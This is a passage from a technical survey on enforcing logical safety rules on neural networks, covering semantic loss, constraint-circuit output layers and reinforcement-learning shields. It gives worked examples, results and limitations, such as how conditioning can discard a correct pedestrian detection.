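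Semantic loss therefore pushes the network to favour one allowed outcome over another, even though the rule does not require it. "Valve only" and "heater and fan" are both allowed, but a network with independent outputs cannot keep both possible without breaking the rule, because if V and H each have a positive probability, so does their forbidden combination. When a camera image leaves it unclear whether a traffic light is red or green, a network trained this way tends to assign near-certainty to one of the two lights being off, without any evidence.

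The same paper shows that the loss is convex for independent outputs only when the rule fixes some variables and leaves the rest free. For other rules, the best solutions may be isolated from one another, so a network that starts near the wrong one must pass through worse solutions to leave it. For a network that can represent any joint distribution, the loss is always convex as a function of that distribution.

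Van Krieken and colleagues argue that conditioning the network's output on the rule doesn't undo the effect of training, although it makes the variables dependent and allows the output to represent uncertainty again. Once a network has reached the minimum of semantic loss, its choice is already fixed, and conditioning doesn't change it.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the missing negative examples instead. They represented each traffic light by two handwritten digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and told the network only whether each pair obeyed the rule. A network with independent outputs learned to read both digits correctly when the training data included pairs that broke the rule, but it reported both lights as off for every input when the data included only pairs that obeyed it. They add that the objection does not apply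 when semantic loss supplements ordinary labels.

In a second paper, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply that this task was unusually informative, because only two 1s break the traffic-light rule and so every negative example shows what a 1 looks like. They trained networks to predict whether two digits differ, a task where reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gives the same answers. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to answer correctly, but 11 had confidently swapped the digits. A network that represented its uncertainty correctly would give each reading a probability of one half. With independent outputs, that means a probability of one quarter for each of the four digit pairs, and the network would then get the answer right only half the time.

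More expressive networks could represent this uncertainty, but only with a suitable loss. Their architecture also mattered. In the traffic-light task, a network that treated the four pairs of digits as unrelated classes identified the digits poorly.

Both sides are partly right about safety rules. Every acceptable output obeys the rule, so training usually has no negative examples, which is the case where Faronius and Dos Martires also saw the bias. But a policy normally learns from labels or rewards as well, and these can correct the bias, so it is most likely to matter for inputs without labels. The swapped digits are a separate danger, because a network that consistently misclassifies its inputs can satisfy a rule formally while violating it in practice.

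### Approximating the gradient

If a rule has no small circuit, training could use an approximate gradient, since it tolerates some noise, but approximating the gradient is also hard in general. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that computing the exact gradient is as hard as computing Z, and that estimating even one derivative to within a fixed relative error, with high probability, is NP-hard.

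The simplest estimate draws outputs from the network and checks which ones satisfy the rule. The number of draws it needs grows with 1/Z, where Z is the probability that an output satisfies the rule, so it works worst at the start of training and improves as the network becomes confident. On a task of adding handwritten four-digit numbers, the estimates were useless for about 700 training steps and then became accurate. For large rules, training may never reach that point, because in the worst case the estimates are accurate only if the network gets all but a fixed number of variables right, however many there are.

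Sampling only from the allowed outputs works better. The derivative of ln Z with respect to a variable's probability p is the average, over these samples, of 1/p when the variable is on and −1/(1 − p) when it is off. For the heater, this gives 0.107/0.5 − 0.893/0.5 = −1.57, as before. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the rule, as long as conditioning on the rule changes the variable's probability by more than some fixed amount. The hard part is then drawing the samples, which requires a satisfiability solver.

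Maene and colleagues compared these estimates with exact gradients from the d4 compiler, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On the driving dataset's rules, sampling allowed outputs scored 0.955. A fuzzy loss that multiplies the clauses' probabilities as if they were independent scored 0.918. (For the valve, it would give 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 instead of 0.56.) Drawing 10,000 outputs from the network scored 0.006, probably because only about one label set in 441,000 is allowed.

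The fuzzy loss fell to between 0.54 and 0.64 on formulas from model-counting competitions. The team then trained on 33 of the easier formulas using the polynomial-time methods, none of which could reliably make the formulas more probable. The solver-based methods were often slower than compiling the formula with d4. That comparison is biased towards compilation, because the team chose only formulas that exact solvers could handle. The tests don't show which approximation works best for rules that a compiler can't handle.

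## Output layers that give violations zero probability

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed and colleagues keeps the constraint circuit at run time as the network's last layer. For every input, it conditions the network's distribution q on the rule that the circuit c represents, so a forbidden output has probability zero, whatever the network has learned.

For the valve controller, the conditioned probabilities calculated earlier sum to 0.536 for opening the valve with the heater off, 0.357 for keeping both off, and 0.107 for running the heater with the fan.

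Training maximizes the probability of the correct output after conditioning, so the loss for a correct output y is −ln q(y) + ln Z. Semantic loss is −ln Z, so ln Z has the opposite sign here. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs, so moving probability from forbidden to allowed outputs doesn't by itself reduce it. If "valve only" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.375 = 0.98. Its derivative with respect to the valve's score is the valve's conditioned probability minus its label, 0.536 − 1 = −0.464. A network trained this way can still give forbidden outputs a high probability before conditioning, so an engineer can't safely remove the layer after training.

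### Outputs that depend on each other

Conditioning an independent policy on the rule adds only the dependence that the rule creates. While the heater is off, the valve and the fan stay independent. The controller therefore can't learn to split its probability equally between "everything off" and "valve and fan on", although the rules allow both. If it gives both some probability, it must also give some to "valve only" and "fan only".

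Ahmed and colleagues solve this by making q a probabilistic circuit, which combines simple distributions through weighted sums and products. For each input, a small extra network called a gating function sets the circuit's weights and probabilities. The simplest useful circuit is a mixture, a weighted sum of several independent policies. An equal mixture of "everything off" and "valve and fan on" is the distribution that the independent controller could not represent.

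A mixture works with any smooth d-DNNF, because a program can make one pass per component and add the weighted results. Suppose the existing controller has weight 0.7, and a second component with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has weight 0.3. The second component's outputs satisfy the rules with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.909, so Z = 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.909 = 0.665. Conditioning raises the second component's weight from 0.3 to 0.41, because its outputs violate the rules less often.

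### Multiplying two circuits

With hundreds of dependent labels, q may need a larger circuit of its own. A program can then multiply q by c the same way it conjoins two rules. It expands the product of two sums into a sum over all pairs of their inputs, and regroups two products as (q_L · q_R)(c_L · c_R) = (q_L · c_L)(q_R · c_R), where L and R stand for the left and right variables.

As with conjunction, both circuits must split their variables in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues call such circuits compatible, and circuits that share a vtree are always compatible. The program multiplies each pair of gates at most once, so it builds the product in time O(|q||c|), where |q| and |c| are the circuits' sizes. Because the product is smooth and decomposable, one more pass sums its values over all outputs to give Z.

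This bound can still be large. If q has 1,000 edges and c has 100,000, the product could have 100 million, which would take a second to evaluate at 100 million operations per second. Ahmed and colleagues note that the product is usually smaller than the bound. Its structure is the same for every input, so an engineer can measure its size before deployment.

### The most probable output

Many systems report their most probable output instead of drawing one at random. For an independent policy, a smooth and decomposable constraint circuit is enough to find this output. For a dependent policy, the method of Ahmed and colleagues also needs both q and c to be deterministic, and it runs in O(|q||c|) time.

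A mixture is usually not deterministic, because several components can produce the same output. Suppose two components have equal weight. The first opens the valve with probability 0.6 and leaves everything else off, and the second turns on the fan with probability 0.6 and leaves everything else off. "Valve only" and "fan only" each have probability 0.3, while "everything off" has 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A program that replaces each sum with a maximum computes only 0.2 for "everything off", so it picks one of the two less likely outputs.

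Ahmed and colleagues use this approximation when q is not deterministic. It may not return the most probable output, but it never returns a forbidden one, because every route through the product circuit ends in an output that c accepts.

### Putting the weights in the constraint circuit

The layer also has a single-circuit version. In this version, the network assigns weights directly to the inputs of each OR gate in the constraint circuit, and a softmax makes the weights at each gate sum to one. The total probability is then always one, so the program doesn't need to compute Z.

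The top gate of the smooth valve circuit has one branch for heater off and one for heater on. If the network weights these branches 0.893 and 0.107, and keeps 0.6 for the valve and 0.3 for the fan in the heater-off branch, the circuit reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly.

This version avoids multiplying circuits, but the rule's compiled form determines how many weights the network has to produce. A small circuit may have too few weights to describe the data well. Ahmed and colleagues add more by copying the circuit or its gates, which leaves the set of allowed outputs unchanged but removes determinism. A large circuit may require a network with a few hundred features to output a million weights, which slows training, so they recommend using two circuits in that case.

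### The first experiments

In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the same kinds of tasks used to test semantic loss. "Valid" is the share of test outputs that obeyed the rule, and "exact" is the share that matched the correct answer completely.

| Method | Grid paths: valid | Grid paths: exact | Sushi rankings: valid | Sushi rankings: exact | Warcraft paths: valid | Warcraft paths: exact |
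|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Semantic loss and entropy penalty | 91.6% | 30.1% | 96.0% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% | 100% | 78.2% |

The 75.2% figure may come from the wrong row of an earlier table, since the paper that introduced the entropy penalty gives 69.9% for semantic loss alone.

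On the Warcraft maps, the layer made every predicted path valid and raised the share of exact matches by 23 percentage points. The plain network's errors were mostly broken paths, since almost every valid path it produced was also correct. Accuracy per edge fell slightly with the layer, from 97.7% to 96.3%, because a complete path along a different route differs from the correct one on many edges.

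The main text and the appendix both give 10¹⁰ as the size of the largest compiled circuit for the Warcraft rule, and cite this size as the reason for using two circuits. The figure may count the allowed paths, which a circuit can represent with far fewer gates. It is unlikely to count gates, because one pass would then take 100 seconds at 100 million operations per second, and the circuit for 12×12 Warcraft paths in the KLay tests has only 1.1 million nodes.

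The appendix also shows that the layer allowed only valid paths of length below 29, a limit taken from the training maps. This inner approximation is safe, but it excludes a longer route even when that route has the lowest total weight. The limit and a compiler designed for sets of paths may help explain why the layer ran on these maps even though Konathala and colleagues later found it too slow.

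The last experiment used 12 datasets with hierarchical labels and 56 to 4,130 classes each. A prediction that includes a class, such as "cat", must also include its parent, "animal". Both the layer and the comparison method guaranteed this, so they could differ only in accuracy. The layer had significantly more exact matches, meaning every label was correct, on 11 datasets and about the same number on the other. On images of algae, exact matches rose from 48.2% with the comparison method to 58.7% with the layer. On the eight gene-function datasets, neither method had more than 8% exact matches.

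### Guarantees without a constraint circuit

The coherent hierarchical network, which Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz introduced in 2020, replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and its subclasses. If the network gives "cat" 0.7 and "animal" 0.4, the layer raises "animal" to 0.7, so any threshold that selects "cat" also selects "animal". This requires no compilation, but it covers only hierarchies and gives no joint distribution over label sets. Later versions handle more general rules.

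CASPER, the layer of Konathala and colleagues, sets the variables one at a time. Before deployment, it goes through them in reverse order and derives the rules that the earlier variables must satisfy for the later ones to have an allowed value. Suppose the valve controller sets V, then F, then H, and has the extra rule that V or H must be on. Removing H combines "V or H" with "H requires F" to give "V or F". This rule stops the controller from turning off both the valve and the fan, which would leave no allowed value for H.

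At run time, CASPER gives each variable in turn its most probable value among those still allowed. The result always satisfies the rule, but it may be much less probable than the best allowed output. If the probabilities for V, H and F are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 and CASPER starts with V, it opens the valve and must then keep the heater off. This output has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054, while keeping the valve closed and running the heater and fan has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

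The guarantee also covers only the top choice. When CASPER changes the network's top choice, it raises the allowed value's probability just above the others, so the forbidden values keep some probability. In one of the paper's examples, only the first of three values is allowed, and CASPER changes their probabilities from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. A policy that samples its actions from the adjusted probabilities would break the rule about 60% of the time.

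Compilation for CASPER can still take exponential time. The exponent depends on how many earlier variables the rules for a single variable, including derived rules, can involve. In the Warcraft tests, compilation stayed manageable, and CASPER was the only guaranteed method that finished on 30×30 maps.

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) writes the rule as a list of alternatives (disjunctive normal form) and gives each alternative its own output function. Suppose a number x must be at least 2 or at most −2. The network produces an unrestricted number z, and the function g(z) = ln(1 + e^z) makes it positive. The first alternative outputs 2 + g(z) and the second outputs −2 − g(−z). The network also learns a probability for each alternative. The output satisfies the rule whichever alternative the network picks.

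Training evaluates every alternative, so the method is practical only for short lists. The plant with 40 pairs of valves and heaters would need about a trillion alternatives (2⁴⁰), even though its constraint circuit is small. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their path rules would need trillions.

### Rules about numbers

MultiplexNet handles numeric rules because each alternative can contain linear inequalities. Many safety rules take this form, such as speed limits and areas that a robot must not enter. Two other designs enforce such rules when a list of alternatives is inconvenient.

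*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) enforces rules of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy C". During training, a solver chooses the weights of the network's last layer, while gradient descent updates the earlier layers. To make the rule hold for every input, DeepSaDe first calculates the range of values the earlier layers can produce. It also copies the input features mentioned in P directly to the last layer so the solver can refer to them. Each gradient step changes the earlier layers and may break the guarantee, so DeepSaDe keeps only versions of the network from immediately after the solver has run.

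The finished network needs no extra computation to enforce the constraints. However, the guarantee holds only for inputs within fixed bounds. Goyal and colleagues suggest setting these bounds to the smallest and largest values in the training data, so an unusual sensor reading could fall outside them.

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the semantic probabilistic layer to continuous outputs. Its rules combine linear inequalities with AND, OR and NOT, so they can describe a map with several obstacles. The normalizing constant Z becomes an integral over the allowed region, and computing it exactly is #P-hard in general. According to the paper, no known circuit form for these rules has the properties that make the Boolean case easy.

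They use polynomials instead. Suppose a robot moves along a one-metre track with an obstacle between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, and the network describes its position y with the density λ₀ + λ₁y + λ₂y². Integrating each term over the free parts of the track gives

Z = 0.8λ₀ + 0.4λ₁ + 0.283λ₂.

The three numbers depend only on the obstacle, so a program computes them once. For each new input, the network supplies the λ values, and computing Z takes three multiplications. In two or more dimensions, the program divides the allowed region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and integrates each term exactly over every piece. The layer uses squared polynomials so that the density is never negative.

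Kurscheidt and colleagues tested the layer on drone videos of a university campus, where they marked the areas that people and vehicles could not enter. Given part of a trajectory, a network predicted other positions along it. An ordinary network that output a mixture of bell curves put about 20% of its probability in forbidden areas in one scene and 15% in the other. The new layer put none there, and on average it also gave the true positions a higher probability density. The largest integration for the campus maps took 17 seconds and was needed only once.

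The layer guarantees that each predicted position is allowed, but not that a straight line between two such positions avoids the obstacles. An obstacle that appears during operation requires a new integration, and the method needs a lot of computation when a rule involves many continuous variables.

### Compiling an ontology

Some organizations already have their rules in an ontology, a formal description of the types of things in a domain and the relations between them. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) turns ontologies into constraint circuits. In its main example, artists and record labels are different types, and only artists can influence artists. If a network predicts from a biography that a record label influenced a band, the circuit outputs 0.

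An ontology can describe any number of people and companies, but a circuit has a fixed number of variables. The compiler therefore describes one pair of things at a time, with variables for the properties of the first, the properties of the second and the relations between them. It starts with a formula that allows too many descriptions and repeatedly removes those that can't occur in any world that satisfies the ontology. The result is an SDD, which has 14 variables in the music example.

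A graphics processor can then check many pairs at once. This was almost three orders of magnitude faster than two standard reasoning programs on large collections of facts, although those programs also handle more expressive ontologies. The main limitation is compilation, because the number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology. The compiler did not finish within ten minutes for some ontologies with no more than 25 types and 25 relations.

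### Consistent outputs can still be wrong

Lazzari and colleagues also measured how often consistent outputs were correct. They generated four datasets from an ontology with ten types and five relations, and trained networks to identify the types of two things and the relations between them. The table gives the range over the four datasets. The semantic-loss row uses the largest weight the team tried. DeepProbLog is an earlier system that combines neural networks with logic programs.

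| Method | Consistent with the ontology | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.7–30.7% | 6.1–30.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.8–100% | 2.1–5.1% |
| Semantic loss | 98.5–100% | 6.3–30.6% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 21.9–50.0% |

On one dataset, semantic loss raised consistency from 0.7% to 100%, but the share of completely correct outputs rose only from 6.1% to 6.3%. The semantic probabilistic layer was the most accurate method on every dataset, yet at least half of its outputs contained an error. CASPER's paths on the 30×30 Warcraft maps were all valid, but only 12.1% had the lowest total weight, compared with 5.1% for a plain network.

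For a safety rule, a valid but suboptimal path may be acceptable. The danger is greater when the rule refers to facts that the network itself has to recognize. Suppose a driving network outputs two variables, "pedestrian ahead" and "brake", and the rule requires braking whenever a pedestrian is ahead. The network gives "pedestrian ahead" a probability of 0.9 but "brake" only 0.05.

| Pedestrian | Brake | Before conditioning | After conditioning |
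|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.095 | 0.655 |
| no | yes | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| yes | no | 0.855 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.045 | 0.310 |

The most probable allowed output is now "no pedestrian, don't brake". Conditioning has removed the contradiction mainly by discarding the network's detection of a pedestrian, which had 90% confidence. As a result, the car hits the pedestrian even though the output satisfies the formula.

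An engineer can prevent this by treating the detected facts as inputs to the rule. In Ahmed and colleagues' method, rules may refer to discrete inputs as well as outputs, and a program fixes a fact in the circuit by setting the values of its two literals. With "pedestrian" fixed to true, the only allowed output is to brake. Lazzari and colleagues tested a similar setup where the types of the two things were already known and the network predicted only the relations. The layer's outputs were still always consistent. Semantic loss hardly changed the plain network's consistency, which ranged from 69% to 89%.

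Fixing the facts makes enforcement depend entirely on the detector. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the rule does not restrict the brake. The networks of van Krieken and colleagues that swapped 0s and 1s had a similar problem, because they misread every digit but still gave the right answers. A layer with a richer q can represent uncertainty between two readings, but if both satisfy the rule equally well, only labels or other evidence can show which is right.

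A low Z indicates that the network's predictions conflict with the rule. In the driving example, Z is 0.145, so the network gave 85.5% of its probability to outputs that break the rule. Conditioning hides this conflict by rescaling the remaining probability to one, even if Z is one in a million. With negligible extra computation, a system can compare Z with a threshold and switch to a fallback action when Z is too low. This check doesn't catch a network that gives nearly all its probability to a wrong output the rule allows, because Z is then close to one.

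## Shields for reinforcement learning policies

A reinforcement-learning policy repeatedly chooses an action and observes how its environment responds, learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An output layer enforces a rule on one prediction at a time, so it can allow an action that breaks no rule now but leaves the policy with no safe action later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

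Their main example is a hot-water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the policy opens the valve. A second later the tank holds at most 99 litres, so a one-step check allows the action. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, during which the level may pass 100. Closing it early would break the wear rule, so the controller has no safe action left. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve is safe only at 93 litres or less. Closing it is safe only at 4 litres or more, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen.

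A shield sits between a policy and its environment and blocks or reweights unsafe actions. Classical shields compute these restrictions automatically.

### Solving a safety game

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields to correct the outputs of hardware designs too complex to verify. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps, all completed before the policy starts to act.

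1. An engineer writes the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends Boolean logic with operators such as X ("at the next step") and G ("always"). Half of the wear rule is G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).
2. A program translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton that reads the observations and actions, and enters an error state when they break a rule. This works for safety rules, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The valve must eventually open" is not a safety rule, because no finite history violates it.
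3. The program combines this automaton with an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes every way the environment might respond. Each state of the combined system pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other.
4. The program solves a safety game, which treats the environment as an opponent. In each round the opponent picks an observation and the controller then picks an action. Starting from all states except the error states, the program repeatedly removes any state in which some observation leaves the controller with only actions that lead to removed states. The states that remain form the winning region, from which the controller can stay safe forever.

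At run time, the shield tracks the current state and permits only actions that lead to another state in the winning region. With the results stored in a table, checking each action takes one lookup. The shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some behaviour in the abstraction could then force a violation.

The tank's game has 602 states. This number is consistent with 100 water levels times six valve histories (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds), plus one state for a broken rule and one for a broken environment model. Computing the shield took less than a second.

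A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe, so it also works with a policy that cannot be retrained.

### Worst-case sizes

| Stage | Worst case |
|---|---|
| LTL formula | length n |
| Nondeterministic automaton | 2^O(n) states |
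| Deterministic automaton | 2^(2^O(n)) states |
| Game | deterministic automaton's states × abstraction's states |
| Solving the game | time linear in the game's states and transitions |

The automaton bounds follow from the analysis in *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012), which also cites a matching double-exponential lower bound for full LTL. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (2018) gives translations that reach the optimal bounds for several types of automaton. Restricting LTL to safety rules does not improve the worst case, because a language used to prove a double-exponential lower bound is a safety rule, as *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out.

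A small example shows where the two exponentials come from. Suppose a lock issues b-bit codes and later accepts a single entry, which must match one of them. An LTL formula for this rule has length at most of order b². But a deterministic automaton needs a different state for each set of codes the lock could have issued, and the 2^b possible codes form 2^(2^b) sets. With five bits, there are 32 codes and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, sets.

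The number of environment states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so 30 Boolean variables can describe about a billion states. Bloem and colleagues therefore store sets of game states as binary decision diagrams, which can be much smaller than a list of every state.

The original shield needs no environment model, but the computation it requires can grow exponentially with the size of the deterministic automaton. When the design makes an error, any of the allowed outputs could be the one it should have produced, so the shield tracks all the possibilities at once. In tests on nine sets of rules for a hardware bus, three sets timed out. One set with 12 automaton states took 0.1 seconds, but another with 12 states did not finish within an hour, probably because it had seven output signals instead of three.

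Many practical rules need much smaller automata. Bloem and colleagues' traffic-light controller must never show green to both roads, must stop all traffic for emergency vehicles, and must show red to both roads before switching the green light from one to the other. The automaton for these rules has three safe states, and the tool built the shield in a fraction of a second.

### How shielding affects learning

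*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning by itself gives no safety guarantee during learning or after deployment. A shield can work from the first training step, before the policy has learned anything.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. Where they report a time, computing the shield took two seconds or less. The shielded learners obeyed their rules, and most learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

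When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner can either penalize the rejected action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second scheme, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions. Even with penalties, the final policy may still propose some, so the shield has to stay on after training. Penalties can also hurt performance. In one grid world, the learner found the best route only when it ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for those rejected.

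The learner's input must also include the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open, because the permitted actions depend on it. Learning with the shield is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and algorithms that normally converge to the best policy still do.

This argument doesn't cover a learner whose updates don't account for the shield. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* that such a learner can settle on a worse policy if it uses a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and the unsafe actions have the remaining 0.6. With a shield, the policy takes the safe actions 25% and 75% of the time. If both earn a reward of 1, the ordinary update raises the second action's score three times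 as fast as the first's, although neither is better. Using the shielded probabilities in the update removes this bias. Subtracting the average reward before the update would also remove it here, but in practice a learner can only estimate that average.

### Reweighting actions by their probability of being safe

Classical shields need facts that are either true or false, but a camera-based detector reports probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore use P(safe|s,a), the probability that action a is safe in state s, and change the policy π to

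π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s) is the sum of π(a|s) · P(safe|s,a) over all actions.

An engineer writes the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilistic facts. A compiler turns the program into a circuit once. At each step, one neural network supplies the action probabilities and another the hazard probabilities. Weighted model counting on the circuit then computes every quantity in the formula.

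In one example, an agent can stay still, move left or move right, and it crashes if it moves towards a ghost. The sensor gives a probability of 0.8 to a ghost on the left and 0.1 to one on the right.

| Action | Original probability | P(safe given action) | Product | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

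The products sum to P(safe|s) = 0.5. The shield reduces the probability of a crash from 0.5 to 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.228. An unsafe action keeps some probability unless P(safe|s,a) is exactly zero, which here would require the sensor to output a ghost probability of exactly 1. The sensor networks in the experiments end in a sigmoid, so their outputs are always below 1.

Some risk remains because the formula conditions on both the action and facts about the world. Given that the outcome is safe, the probability of a ghost on the left falls from 0.8 to 0.61, much as conditioning discarded the pedestrian in the earlier driving example. But conditioning doesn't change where the ghost actually is, so an agent that goes left still has an 80% chance of crashing.

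A shield that rounds each sensor reading to 0 or 1 would do better in this case. It would forbid moving left and choose between the other two actions with equal probability, giving a crash probability of 0.05. It does worse when a serious risk falls below the rounding threshold. If the reading on the left were 0.4, rounding would permit every action and leave the crash probability at 0.26, while reweighting would reduce it to 0.22.

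Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the program's own probabilities. A policy could still learn to take risky actions that earn high rewards, so they also add the shielded policy's semantic loss, −ln P(safe|s), to the training objective.

### Results with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with a shield that rounds the sensor readings and rejects unsafe actions. A variant of the rejection shield accepts any action with a small probability. In the Stars task, an agent collects stars while avoiding fires. Pacman adds moving ghosts, and in Car Racing the car must stay off the grass. The table shows violations over 600,000 training steps with noisy sensors, averaged over five runs and scaled to between 0 and 1 for each task.

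| Task | PPO, no shield | Rejection shield | Rejection with exceptions | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable actions | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curvier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

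The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations, or tied for the fewest, on every task except the first. Its average scaled return over the six tasks was 0.68, higher than PPO's 0.64 and the rejection shield's 0.62.

Many violations remain. In Pacman with one ghost, a value of 1 means 7,000 violations, so 0.65 is about 4,550. On the smoother racing track, the rejection shield did worse than no shield, and perfect sensors did not help (0.84). Yang and colleagues attribute this to the car's inertia, which the safety sensors do not capture.

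### Looking several steps ahead

A ProbLog program can also describe what might happen over several steps, which reduces violations but makes the circuit much larger. Yang and colleagues measured this in Pacman.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time | Scaled violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
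| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

Evaluation takes roughly 80 microseconds per unit of circuit size in every row, so faster software would help. But the circuit grows 45-fold from three steps to four, and growth like that would soon cancel out any fixed speedup. The engineer also has to specify in the program how the ghosts might move, which again requires a model of the environment.

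In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues proposed learning the long-term risk instead. Their policy chooses between options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The shield reweights the options with Yang and colleagues' formula, using the probability that the whole option runs safely. If an option has three steps that are safe with independent probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, this probability is 0.45, whereas a one-step shield would use only the first step's probability of 1.

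An option can unfold in different ways, so its safety is an average over all of them. Let p be the probability that the first action is safe, β the probability that the option then ends, and v the safety of continuing it from the next state. The option's safety is the average of

p · (β + (1 − β) · v).

A neural network called a critic estimates this value. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the value of the expression for that step, using the critic's estimate for the next state as v. The circuit computes p, and training uses experience instead of a model of how the environment changes. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the exact formula gives the correct value if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The trained critic only approximates that value, so the shield can't guarantee that an option is safe.

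The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school time. On the larger of two maps, the agent also had to avoid a military zone by taking a long detour. With a one-step shield, the agent had few violations but never learned to reach its destination. It did learn to with option shielding. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent had 83% fewer violations than with a method that adjusts a penalty for violations during training. The penalty method had about 770 violations in the tuning runs, so the reduction would leave roughly 130. Training the critic in advance brought violations close to zero, but it requires collecting training data first, which may itself involve violations.

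On the smaller map, the agent had a 0.3 probability at each step of repeating its previous move regardless of the action it chose, so stopping next to a pedestrian could fail. The one-step rules treat stopping as always safe. Both shields led to nearly optimal routes, but option shielding had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield, or 98% fewer with a critic trained in advance. These tests used correct rules, noise-free sensors and hand-designed options.

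### What the guarantee depends on

**The environment model.** A classical shield guarantees safety only if its abstraction of the environment includes everything the environment can do. When the environment does something else, the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define moves to a state that counts as permanently won. This is reasonable when solving the game, because the controller shouldn't have to prepare for events that the abstraction rules out. At run time, however, the shield permits every action from then on. For example, if a faulty pipe adds 3 litres to a tank in one second and the abstraction rules that out, the shield no longer protects the tank. An engineer can prevent this by making that state trigger an alarm and a fallback action.

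A more cautious abstraction includes more possible behaviours. The guarantee then covers more situations, but the shield blocks more actions.

Sensor errors can make a shield enforce the wrong rules. If a water gauge is stuck, for example, the shield enforces the rules for the wrong water level. Yang and colleagues report more than 99% accuracy for their noisy sensors, but they tested them on only 100 images. That is too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, at which an agent would misread its surroundings about 6,000 times in 600,000 steps.

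Observations can also arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields that permit an action only if it is safe in every state the system could have reached since the last observation. The shield must store the actions taken during the delay, which multiplies the number of game states by the number of possible action sequences. With five actions and a delay of four steps, the game can have 625 times as many states.

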